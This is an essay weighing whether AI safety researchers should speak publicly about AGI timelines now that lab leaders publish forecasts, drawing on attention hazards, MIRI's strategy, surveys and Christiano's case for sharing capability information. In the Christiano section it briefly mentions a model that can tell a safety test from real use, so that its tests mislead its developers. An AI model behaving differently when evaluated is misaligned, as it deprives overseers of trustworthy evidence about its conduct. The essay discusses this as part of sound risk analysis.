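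Duleba was repeating what colleagues had told her, since the attitude predated her arrival. Her comment still supports Taylor's recollection that people at MIRI saw talk about AGI as dangerous, and it is better evidence of restraint than MIRI's 2018 secrecy policy. A reader in the same discussion also described wanting to help Darren McKee with a book explaining AI safety to the public but holding back, partly for fear that wider public knowledge would speed up AI development.

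Duleba also mentioned motives for silence that had nothing to do with acceleration and little to do with the labs' forecasts. Many people had avoided raising the danger with outsiders because they expected to be dismissed or misunderstood, thought it would be fruitless, or didn't want to frighten anyone. "I think it's time to freak them out", she wrote. MIRI had learned from months of media appearances and polling that the public was much more receptive than people in the technology industry had been.

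Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, gave a fuller explanation of MIRI's decision in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He wrote that OpenAI's latest models had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, that the public and policymakers had responded sensibly to warnings, and that machine learning researchers had begun to take the risk of extinction more seriously. As part of this last change, he cited a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. Lab leaders therefore influenced MIRI's decision by admitting the danger, but Bourgon did not list their forecasts of when AGI would arrive among his reasons.

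Bourgon argued mainly that the benefit of speaking had risen. He said much less about the hazard, which Duleba's colleagues thought had fallen. The moderate version allows for both changes. The update also included a poll from autumn 2023, the sort of information that people had discouraged Taylor from publishing in 2017. MIRI's researchers expected AGI in a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

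People who make this argument seldom name Altman and Amodei. By early 2025 some people in AI safety were citing both men's statements that AGI might arrive within about three years, and were also urging the field to communicate more with the public. But they cited the statements as evidence that time was short, not as permission to speak. Using the forecasts that way depends on Altman and Amodei being right, or at least well informed, whereas the already-public argument holds even if they are wrong, as long as people listened to them.

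Nobody seems to have published a full defence of speaking out that begins with the lab leaders' forecasts. People have mostly made the argument in replies and asides, where they don't need to say whether the hazard is gone or only small enough to accept.

### Whether silence ever protected anything

The argument assumes that silence once did some good. If talk about AGI had never attracted money or talent, silence would have been pointless in 2015 too, and the lab leaders' announcements would have changed nothing. The best-known evidence that talk did matter comes from Altman.

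On 3 February 2023, three weeks before he published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky is a co-founder of MIRI and was one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI. In the same post, reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023), Altman added that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind raise money, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

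If Altman is right, some of the people who listened to Yudkowsky's warnings that AGI could be catastrophic went on to found companies to build it, as safety researchers had feared. The lab leaders' claims about AGI, which are said to have made silence pointless, would then stem partly from Yudkowsky's own public warnings. Lab leaders and their critics were still in contact in 2023, when Altman sent a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* to at least one outside reader, who published notes on it as *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*.

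Altman's remark shouldn't carry too much weight. He offered no evidence for it, and Yudkowsky was one of OpenAI's harshest critics, so the credit may have been partly a taunt. How much of Yudkowsky's influence came from his warnings is also unclear. According to Bourgon's history of MIRI, when he and two others founded the institute in 2000, they aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and MIRI turned to the dangers around 2003. Someone who first read him in 2001 may have picked up his enthusiasm for building AI without ever reading his later warnings.

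The examples also vary in strength. A researcher could introduce a founder to a funder privately while saying nothing in public. Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, traced his expectations to a book by Kurzweil. The claim about OpenAI fits the theory of attention hazards better. Two months before Altman's post, Yudkowsky wrote that as far as he could remember the two had never met, so any influence on Altman's decision probably came through Yudkowsky's writing or through people who had read it.

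Even if Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AGI, he may not have sped it up by much. Developers also needed computing power and data, which were growing for other reasons, and somebody else might have persuaded the same founders a year or two later. Altman's remark makes it likely that early talk about AGI had some effect on who built it, but we can't estimate from it how many months or years the world lost.

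Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind at a time when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window", meaning far beyond the range of ideas that people could take seriously in public. This supports the already-public argument, because one person could matter much more when almost nobody else was talking about AGI than a new voice could in 2026. But the same history also shows that a warning can draw people into building AGI, which makes it harder to believe that one more voice would have exactly zero effect. OpenAI's origins don't show how much a new warning would speed up AGI development today.

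### What silence costs

Safety researchers had already debated online in 2019 whether to discuss timelines in public. Critics of secrecy worried most about mistakes, since a forecast that only a few people have examined is more likely to be wrong, and a researcher who relies on it may choose the wrong work. Someone who expects AGI in five years will want methods that work on today's models, while someone who expects it in thirty has time to start from basic theory. If the private forecast is badly wrong, the researcher may waste years of effort.

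Secrecy also makes people repeat one another's work. Each newcomer has to reconstruct the arguments for short timelines, guess why respected people disagree, and decide whom to trust. If safety researchers won't share their reasoning, outsiders, including other AI researchers, may conclude that it is weak.

A less obvious harm of silence is the loss of common knowledge, which exists when everyone in a group knows something and knows that the others know it. Ten researchers may each privately believe that AGI is close and that their employers should slow down. If each thinks the other nine disagree, none will propose slowing down. The moderator who defended LessWrong's promotion of the overhang post gave a similar reason. Publishing the post might not have changed many minds, but it could have shown people that others shared their view.

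Leahy and Gabe made a harsher version of this complaint in an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. They wrote that many people in AI safety believed there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die unless AGI development stopped, but hadn't said so publicly, and that some had emphasized milder beliefs instead. They argued that the community was thereby "making it more costly for people who do say it to say it", because anyone who spoke plainly looked like an extremist. They added that researchers who felt the Overton window kept them from speaking were themselves the window. On this view, each person's silence makes it harder for the others to speak, and no announcement by a chief executive changes that, because the safety researchers still haven't given their own opinion.

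Even if silence can do harm, speaking publicly may not be the best remedy. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with its strategy in a note to Bourgon's strategy update. She accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought it should keep a substantial focus on research. She thought technical arguments aimed at government advisers, regulators and decision-makers at the labs were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A researcher who agreed with her could consider the attention hazard negligible and still decline to write newspaper articles about AGI because the time is better spent on other work.

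In 2019, defenders of secrecy mostly wanted researchers to keep quiet about their reasons for expecting AGI soon. One compared AGI to nuclear weapons and thought physicists had been sensible not to discuss openly whether a bomb was possible. If a researcher expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would work well together, publishing that reason could lead somebody to combine them. A critic replied that the danger depends on the reason being correct. Predictions about AI are usually wrong, so a secret reason for expecting AGI soon is probably less dangerous than the researcher thinks, and more in need of outside checking. The defender mostly agreed, but noted that private discussion can catch some of the same mistakes.

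A strategy can also reveal details that its author never mentions. The defender's example was the American Space Shuttle, which the US government justified with claimed savings that didn't add up. Soviet officials assumed the Americans had a secret use for it and built a copy to be ready. There was no secret use, but if there had been, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. A respected researcher who suddenly announces a short timeline and refuses to explain it could prompt a similar search. Chief executives have probably made this less likely, because their forecasts had already given competitors plenty of reason to look.

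The critics were also unconvinced by people who claimed that even their reasons for secrecy were too dangerous to share, because outsiders can't tell them from people who are bluffing to gain status. A defender pointed out that this is unfair to an honest researcher, who must either reveal something harmful or accept an undeserved loss of reputation. The critics answered that such a researcher could describe a historical parallel, or show the information to someone both sides trust, who could then vouch for the danger.

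One of the critics pointed out that people had faced the same choice about two decades earlier, when they had to decide whether to publish the idea that an AI might improve itself very rapidly. Publishing it could have encouraged researchers to build self-improving AI, but the critic thought it had clearly been the right decision. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky, who did much to spread the idea, complicates the precedent. The warnings helped create the field of AI safety, but if Altman is right, they also helped create OpenAI. A person can still judge that the benefit of publishing outweighed this downside.

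Most of the harm from silence comes from researchers hiding their reasons. Nobody can check a date for mistakes without the reasoning behind it, and a newcomer who hears "2030" still has to work out why. Lab leaders have mostly published dates and said how confident they are, with a few exceptions such as Anthropic's account of scaling. The argument that the information is already public therefore best supports stating a date, which does the least to reduce the harm. Explaining the reasons would do more good, but the argument supports it less because the explanation may include ideas that the labs haven't published.

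The critic who offered the precedent also suggested a compromise. A researcher could publish a full range of dates with probabilities and say roughly how much of the forecast rested on technical ideas that should stay private. The researcher could also publish the rest of the reasoning, such as how often past predictions of this kind have come true. This would improve common knowledge and let others check part of the forecast. The defender's worry about partial explanations would remain, because a reader who sees three of a researcher's five reasons may mistake them for the whole case and reject it as weak.

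## Whether a public claim is a believed claim

People can read Altman's forecasts on every front page without believing them. According to the already-public argument, lab leaders have drawn the attention that researchers were trying to avoid. That could mean only that the forecasts have been published, or that everyone who matters now accepts them, and the evidence for these two readings is very different.

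### Four states of a claim

A claim is published once anyone who looks for it can find it. People notice the claim when they come across it, and believe it when they think it is likely enough to act on. The claim is commonly known when the people in an audience also know that the others believe it. Legg's 2011 forecast had been published for years before many people noticed it.

Suppose a finance minister reads Altman's *Reflections* and takes the claim that OpenAI knows how to build AGI for advertising, because a company that needs investors' money has a reason to say so whether or not it is true. She leaves her budget as it was. If a scientist she respects then tells her the same thing, she may believe it and decide to fund a national AI project. The scientist would then have caused what the researchers who kept quiet feared, without adding anything to what Altman wrote.

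Now suppose the minister believes the claim but thinks every other finance minister regards it as hype. She has little reason to hurry and nobody to negotiate with. Once she learns that they believe it too, she has reason both to race them and to propose a treaty. Common knowledge can therefore make AGI more dangerous, make cooperation easier, or do both at once.

Belief also comes in degrees. A minister who gives Altman a 5% chance of being right might pay for a study, and one who gives him 30% might pay for a data centre. A minister may even act without believing him at all, if she thinks a rival government believes him. The strong version of the argument fails if one more speaker would raise a minister's estimate enough to change what she does, but the moderate version can still hold if the rise is small.

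### Bostrom on ideas that are already public

In the paper that defined attention hazards, Bostrom wrote that it would be a mistake to suppose that, because an idea is in the public domain, "there can be no further harm in discussing the idea". Further discussion makes the idea more likely to come to mind, and how much people talk about an idea is one sign of how much can be done with it.

The definition of an attention hazard counts against the strong version. Such a hazard can come from ideas that people already know, so publication of the forecasts alone doesn't show that the hazard is gone. It would for a data hazard, because a second copy of a blueprint gives an engineer nothing new.

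The definition doesn't prove that a hazard remains, either. An idea can become so prominent that one more mention makes no difference to anybody. Whether AGI had reached that point by 2026 depends on who was listening and how they interpreted what they heard.

Bostrom also warned that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire". Someone who discovers that others are hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and study it harder. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The warning applies better to organised secrecy than to one person's restraint. Nobody notices a blog post that a researcher never wrote, but the pressure that Taylor described at MIRI eventually became the subject of a public essay. Even one person's silence is easier to notice, though, when the subject is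 in the news. If journalists ask a researcher about Altman's latest forecast and the researcher refuses to answer, they may suspect that there is something to hide.

### How people received the forecasts

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change, with a promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist would be pleased at first, then wonder why the company was still pumping oil and whether it was lying. Alexander doubted OpenAI's promise to be careful later while accepting that dangerous AI was coming, so a reader could fully share his distrust of OpenAI and still expect AGI.

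Alexander also passed on a more cynical theory from the writer Brian Chau, that OpenAI can promote itself by warning that its products might become superintelligent and take over the world. The warning sounds self-critical, whereas people would recognise self-promotion if OpenAI called itself exciting and innovative. Alexander wasn't sure the theory was fair, since OpenAI had talked about safety ever since its founding. But anyone who accepts it will treat even a chief executive's warning about extinction as advertising. In 2026, a critic described the labs' reports on their own models as advertising, and one reader replied that companies selling to other businesses don't normally promote a product by calling it extremely dangerous.

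Some people rejected Altman's claims for technical reasons. Two weeks after the 2023 post, Daniel Bashir argued in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet* (2023) that fundamental limitations stood between models like ChatGPT and AGI. Someone who agrees with Bashir objects to the forecast itself, so hearing it from a more trustworthy person may not do much to persuade them.

*Reflections* drew a stronger reaction in January 2025. A reporter for the technology news site VentureBeat (2025) estimated by eye that responses were split about evenly between people who embraced OpenAI's optimism and people who thought the company was "full of it". His estimate covered people who post about AI online, so it is weak evidence of what anyone else thought. He wrote that he had never seen such hype in 15 years of writing about technology. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, posted examples of OpenAI's newest reasoning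 model falling short of AGI. Ed Zitron, who works in public relations, told journalists to stop printing everything Altman said as if it were true. In a Bloomberg interview published the same day as *Reflections*, Altman also said AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term, which gave doubters a specific timeframe to reject.

Even people who worry about AGI sometimes discount what the labs say. A spring 2025 guide for newcomers to AI safety cited forecasts by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis near the beginning. One reader called this a weak opening because chief executives have strong motives to predict short timelines, and compared them to tobacco executives discussing the safety of tobacco. Another noted that Elon Musk had predicted almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. The guide's author replied that someone might reasonably ask the car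 industry how fast cars will be in five years, but agreed that nobody should simply defer to it. The author also said the guide's case didn't rest on the executives' forecasts.

Official and press accounts often presented the leaders' dates as one extreme. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, placed Hassabis "on the optimistic side", next to a 2023 survey in which machine learning researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2047. Gizmodo drew a similar contrast in the headline *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

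Experts were still more cautious than the lab leaders in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked a panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert gave this an 80% probability and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. To meet the survey's high standard for AGI, a commercial system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on nearly all useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

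A minister who dismisses Altman therefore has some expert support, though the panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. Its experts expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

### Whether ChatGPT had already ended the silence

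People may have started paying attention because of what the labs released rather than what their leaders said. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before most of the forecasts that made headlines. By the time Alexander replied to Altman, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander thought they had overreacted. The forecasters can't have taken the new date from Altman's post, where he wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future.

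Others writing at the time also blamed the products. In the February 2023 essay *AGI in sight*, Conjecture employees wrote that GPT-3 and then ChatGPT had started the race in earnest. In a comment on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a former climate activist wrote that ChatGPT had attracted billions from people who would otherwise never have looked into AI. The commenter added that a week earlier Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University, had told a Chinese Communist Party conference that China must go all in to beat the United States to AGI. The speech would be a striking example of the feared reaction, but the commenter didn't show that ChatGPT had prompted it.

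*Just Pivot to AI* claims more specifically that ChatGPT convinced Meta's AI researchers of the scaling hypothesis. Meta had released its own chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before ChatGPT. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said Blenderbot was boring "because it was made safe". ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days. Meta already knew it could build a chatbot, so the lesson it took from ChatGPT was probably how many people wanted one. That demand is a reason to invest whether or not larger models lead to AGI, and LeCun continued to argue that language models lack a basic understanding of the world.

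MIRI also attributed its turn towards public communication more to the release of ChatGPT than to any chief executive's forecast. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon wrote that developments like the release of ChatGPT seemed to have widened what many groups, including policymakers, were willing to discuss. He also credited public statements, mostly by people outside the labs. Yudkowsky's article in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and statements by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio "seemed pivotal". Later in 2023, the leader of the US Senate, Chuck Schumer, opened a forum on AI by asking his guests how likely they thought a doomsday was. Another reason for MIRI's decision, unrelated to public opinion, was that its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time.

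If ChatGPT drew most of the public's attention to AI, researchers' silence stopped hiding the subject about two years before Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. That would hardly change the argument's practical conclusion, because a researcher deciding whether to speak needn't care what drew the attention. But unlike a forecast, ChatGPT shows people what AI can do today, and they need a further argument to conclude that it will soon do most of what people can. Researchers had been withholding that argument. So even if ChatGPT explains why people noticed AI, that doesn't show they came to expect AGI.

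### Rival labs

The argument is strongest for companies that were already trying to build the most capable AI, because they did not have to infer one another's aims. By autumn 2025 Meta had joined OpenAI in saying that it intended to build superhuman AI, according to information given to respondents in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the French company Mistral met world leaders at the G7 summit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026). Each of them could hardly doubt that the others took AGI seriously, so the claim was close to common knowledge among the leading labs.

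A researcher who told these companies that AGI might be near would be repeating their own plans to them. Explaining why it might be near is riskier, because the explanation could provide a useful idea that a lab is missing even if it already expects AGI. Lab employees don't all agree with their chief executives, as LeCun's doubts show, so a respected colleague might still persuade an engineer to change projects.

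### Investors

Investors had noticed AI, but it is harder to tell how many expected AGI, because most surveys asked them about returns. The 544 investors in BCG's *2026 Global Investor Survey* (2026) generally thought the market was too optimistic about AI's future impact. Nine in ten of the 1,000 affluent Americans in Janus Henderson's *2026 Investor Survey* (2026) had at least some concerns about investing in AI, and their most common fear was that AI wouldn't live up to the hype. Even so, 61% expected it to improve returns over the next five years.

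The most enthusiastic answers came from a May 2026 survey of 100 senior investors at pension funds, insurers and wealth managers. *Pro Investors Think AI-Induced Growth Booster Is Close* (Cheesley, 2026) reported that they were convinced more computing power would bring a breakthrough in AI capabilities that year. But Robocap, the fund manager that commissioned the survey, invests in AI and robotics. A breakthrough also needn't mean AGI, and none of these results shows what share of investors expected AGI by any particular date.

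Critics of the 2025 guide cited the labs' revenue projections as indirect evidence that the labs didn't believe their public claims about AGI. OpenAI reportedly expected to take in $100 billion to $120 billion in 2029, less than half of what Microsoft already earned in a year, and one critic thought a company about to build AGI should expect far more. The guide's author replied that revenue would lag behind what AI could do, and that OpenAI probably thought investors wouldn't believe higher figures. If so, OpenAI doubted that its investors fully believed in AGI. A critic then asked why people should trust OpenAI's predictions about AGI but not its predictions about ordinary revenue.

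Investors don't have to believe in AGI to speed it up. Someone who expects AI to replace much office software has enough reason to fund a frontier lab. Researchers' silence about AGI could never have kept that money out, which supports the already-public argument. But many investors had heard the lab leaders' claims without fully believing them and still thought the market overrated AI, and a researcher they trusted might persuade some of them to invest more.

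### Governments

At least one very senior official took the chief executives at their word. In a speech on 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, argued that the European Union's next long-term budget should be able to respond quickly to change. When officials negotiated the current one, she said, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) note in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that the Commission's plan for AI also anticipated that the next generation of models could be a leap towards AGI.

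Scientists then asked the Commission where the forecast came from. After a lengthy process, it disclosed that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The scientists called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in an open letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), and asked her to retract the claim. RTÉ reported in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* that more than 70 had signed by 10 November. A week later, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) put the number above 200.

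Unlike the sceptical finance minister, von der Leyen believed the lab leaders without an independent researcher vouching for them, which is good evidence for the already-public argument. But other European officials then saw a large group of scientists dismiss her source as advertising, so they had little reason to assume that everyone in government now expected AGI. Her belief also led to less than one might expect. Negele and colleagues concluded that European institutions had limited awareness of frontier AI and that their strategies didn't match the speed and scale of the competition. They recommended that von der Leyen commission a report on how to prepare.

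American national security specialists were more convinced. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them for *AI and the Future of National Security*, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Respondents gave the years by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The median best guess was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. The 2032 guess is 18 years earlier than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in a partly overlapping survey, though the two groups answered differently worded questions.

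The sample probably leans towards people who already took AI seriously. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and their recommendations, and 85% of those who replied worked on AI's risks or opportunities as part of their job. Tkeshelashvili pointed out in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it chose not to release to the public at first. Respondents may have been reacting to the model more than to anything a chief executive had said about AGI.

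Their written answers show the gap between believing a claim and knowing that others believe it. They agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimated the pace of AI. One wrote that it "does not yet feel the AGI", and another that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still". Perhaps many of their colleagues also expected AGI but hadn't said so, or perhaps the respondents were unusual and their colleagues thought it was far off. A survey of people who already work on AI can't show which is true. In either case, a respected outsider could still make a difference by persuading the doubters or by showing the believers that others agree with them.

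It is much less clear what officials would do next. Some respondents wanted the United States to concentrate on winning, while others wanted to move resources into "arms control" even if that made American AI less capable. MIRI saw a similar reluctance to speak among people who try to influence officials. It wrote in its communications strategy that many employees of more diplomatic organisations agreed with it in private but offered "the watered-down version" in public. For governments, then, the lab leaders' claims were published and widely noticed, and some officials believed them, but the claims were far from common knowledge.

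### The public

The share of American adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). By then, only 3% had heard nothing at all, and the share who had heard a lot had grown just one point since June 2025, so another forecast from Altman was unlikely to reach many new people. But the question was about AI in general, and someone who has heard a lot about chatbots may never have heard that AGI could arrive by 2030.

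Poll results about belief vary greatly with the wording of the question. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 for a study published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Three quarters thought someone would develop "expert-level AI", able to match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and 67% expected superhuman AI. Respondents had first read that several large companies were working on expert-level AI, and the question gave no date. They agreed much less about the timing.

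Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people". Just over half said that it was likely or had already happened. Their answers about particular jobs suggest that few of them had thought through what this would mean. YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals now, and how it would compare in ten years:

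| Task | AI at least equal to professionals now | AI at least equal in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |

People gave nearly the same answers for 2036 as for 2026, though anyone who believed Altman or Amodei would expect all the figures in the last column to be close to 100%. They seem to have learned what AI could do from using it or reading about it, and then assumed that it would stay roughly the same. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026 a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is what people who keep making that assumption would say.

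It is easy to read too much into these numbers, because people can give a pollster a short timeline without changing their plans, votes or savings. Americans surveyed in 2018 put a 54% chance on "high-level machine intelligence" within ten years, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. The term meant machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Their estimate was close to the odds Legg gave for AGI by 2028, yet few people would say that Americans in 2018 expected AGI.

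The already-public argument is therefore weakest when applied to the general public, but the public is also the audience least able to speed up AI directly. Most voters can't fund a frontier lab or train a model, but they can support regulation, which is why MIRI asked people who had "largely kept silent" about the danger to begin by talking to friends and family. Some members of the public will still become engineers or start companies. The 2025 guide acknowledged that it might alert more people to AGI, but predicted that it would add proportionally far more people to AI safety than to AI development.

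## How much one more voice could speed up AI development

The strong version of the already-public argument would hold if one more speaker persuaded nobody that AGI is near, or if the people persuaded could do nothing to speed it up. Some people, especially in governments, could still be persuaded in 2026, but an investor or official who comes to believe that AGI is near still has to find a way to bring it closer. The harm therefore depends on how much sooner AGI would arrive because that person spoke, given everything others had already said.

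### Why each new enthusiast adds less

Suppose factories can make 100,000 advanced AI chips this year and the labs already want 150,000. A researcher's forecast persuades an investor to give one lab another billion dollars. That lab can now outbid its rivals, so it gets more chips and they get fewer. Everyone pays a higher price, but the factories still make only 100,000 chips. This is an example of diminishing returns, where each extra dollar adds less because the other things a lab needs stay fixed. If chips had been plentiful and money scarce, the same billion would have bought a lot of extra computing power.

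The extra billion still has some effect, because higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand and AI companies can outbid phone makers for parts that both need. Diminishing returns make this effect small, and a small effect supports the moderate version of the argument more than the strong one.

A rough calculation shows that how much one person could speed up AI development depends on how much is already being spent on it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. If progress depended only on computation, someone who permanently raised the total by 1% would bring every later milestone forward by about a day and a half, because tenfold annual growth adds 1% in that time. Doubling the total would bring them forward by more than three months. In 2015, when few people were paying for AGI research, winning over one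 rich founder might have come close to doubling the money. By 2026 a researcher would have had to bring in enormous sums to add even 1%, and labs would have had to find chips to buy with the money.

### Christiano's case for telling people what AI can do

The most careful defence of the moderate version concerns a slightly different kind of speech: telling the public what existing AI models can and cannot do. Paul Christiano argued that researchers should do this in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He had helped to start ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, and he wanted it to publish more of its work, including the tasks it used to test models, the results, and even small improvements to AI agents where these were hard to separate from the results. He accepted that publishing might attract more investment in AI but thought it would still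 make the world safer.

Christiano wrote the post in July 2023 at the team's request. He spoke only for himself and said he was not offering a complete or convincing argument. He wanted to explain his view in about as much detail as other people had explained the case against sharing, which they had mostly not written down.

Christiano thought the benefits were large because much of the danger comes from surprise. A company that underestimates its model may not protect it well enough from theft. It may also trust a safety test because it wrongly believes the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments are more likely to respond to a dangerous ability if they know about it. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI "by tens of percent".

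He gave several reasons to expect little acceleration. People who wanted to build bigger models were already pushing so hard that they were running short of computing power, money and trained scientists, so exciting more people would have a less than proportional effect. Those people also knew the models from daily use, so a published evaluation would mostly inform outsiders. He added that progress depends on many things, so most of them can't have a giant effect. People with extreme fears about acceleration, he said, blamed causes that together seemed to explain "way more than 100% of the variance" in the pace of progress.

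Christiano also doubted that publicity was needed to inspire new techniques. One example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it even earlier. A researcher who kept quiet about it would have delayed very little.

Weighing these considerations, Christiano made what he called "a wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He also argued that AI agents built from readable steps are unusually safe, so speeding them up might help. One critic disputed this, expecting developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to inspect. But the critic still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and Christiano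 agreed that a reader could reject his view of agents and still accept the rest of his argument.

Christiano's point about diminishing returns also applies to talk of timelines, since a lab short of chips gains little from new enthusiasm, whatever its source. The ratio of benefit to harm, 5 to 10, is harder to apply. A bare forecast gives engineers less to work with than a detailed evaluation, but it is also less useful to everyone else. A company can improve its security after learning that its model can break into computers, but it can do much less with the news that a researcher expects AGI in 2030. If a forecast did a fifth as much good as an evaluation and caused the same acceleration, the ratio would fall to between 1 and 2. At a tenth as much good, it would be between 0.5 and 1, and the researcher should probably keep quiet. Supporting the forecast with evidence about current models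 would bring it closer to what Christiano was defending.

### A day now against a day later

Christiano also argued that some of the time lost to acceleration is regained, because faster progress now leads to slower progress later. If the labs buy every available chip today, they can train bigger models next year. But for the next increase they must wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and for the one after that they must wait for someone to build new factories.

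He expected the effect to be strongest for AI agents, because developers were spending billions on larger models and perhaps only millions on turning them into agents. Someone would eventually notice and make the easy improvements. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day in 2023, the world would later get back about half a day, and he considered any figure from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable.

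The later time would also be more valuable. Once AI systems became dangerous, far more people would work on making them safe, and they could study failures in the laboratory instead of guessing at them. Christiano thought a day at that stage was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was already worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected that value to double several more times.

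Suppose that speeding up AI development by one day now gives back *r* days later, and that each later day is worth *v* present days. The net gain, in present days, is then *r* × *v* − 1. Christiano's main guesses are *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, which make the net gain zero. The table gives the result for other values, including a case in which acceleration now leads to more acceleration later.

| Days that come back (*r*) | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
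|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

When the trade breaks even, AGI still arrives half a day sooner, but more of the remaining time falls in the period when safety work is most productive, which makes up for the loss. If a later day is worth two present ones, Christiano's range for *r* gives results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He had measured neither *r* nor the value of a later day, so the arithmetic can't settle whether acceleration is harmful, though it does show what someone has to believe to be relaxed about it.

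Christiano thought humanity would have been safer if it had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012, at great expense and on worse computers, because scaling up further would then have been much harder. By 2023 he thought more acceleration was harmful on balance, though much less harmful than many people feared.

A footnote in Christiano's post makes the 0.5 figure hard to use for timelines. If every kind of progress speeds up by a day, AGI arrives a day sooner, so the average of *r* across all kinds of progress must be zero. Neglected areas such as agents are above the average, and Christiano put improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware "well below 0". A new chip factory keeps producing chips for years, including the years when time is most valuable. Someone who says that AGI is near can't choose where excited investors put their money. If much of it goes into factories and power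 stations, the negative row of the table is more relevant than the row for 0.5.

The figure for *v* is also out of date. Christiano was comparing 2023 with a later period of very powerful AI, and by late 2026 that period had either begun or was much closer. A day lost in 2026 may be one of the valuable days he hoped to save. If a later day is now worth only 1.2 present ones, getting back half a day leaves the world 0.4 days worse off. Christiano thought AI's growing role in research would make later days more productive but also make time harder to win back, and that these two effects would cancel out.

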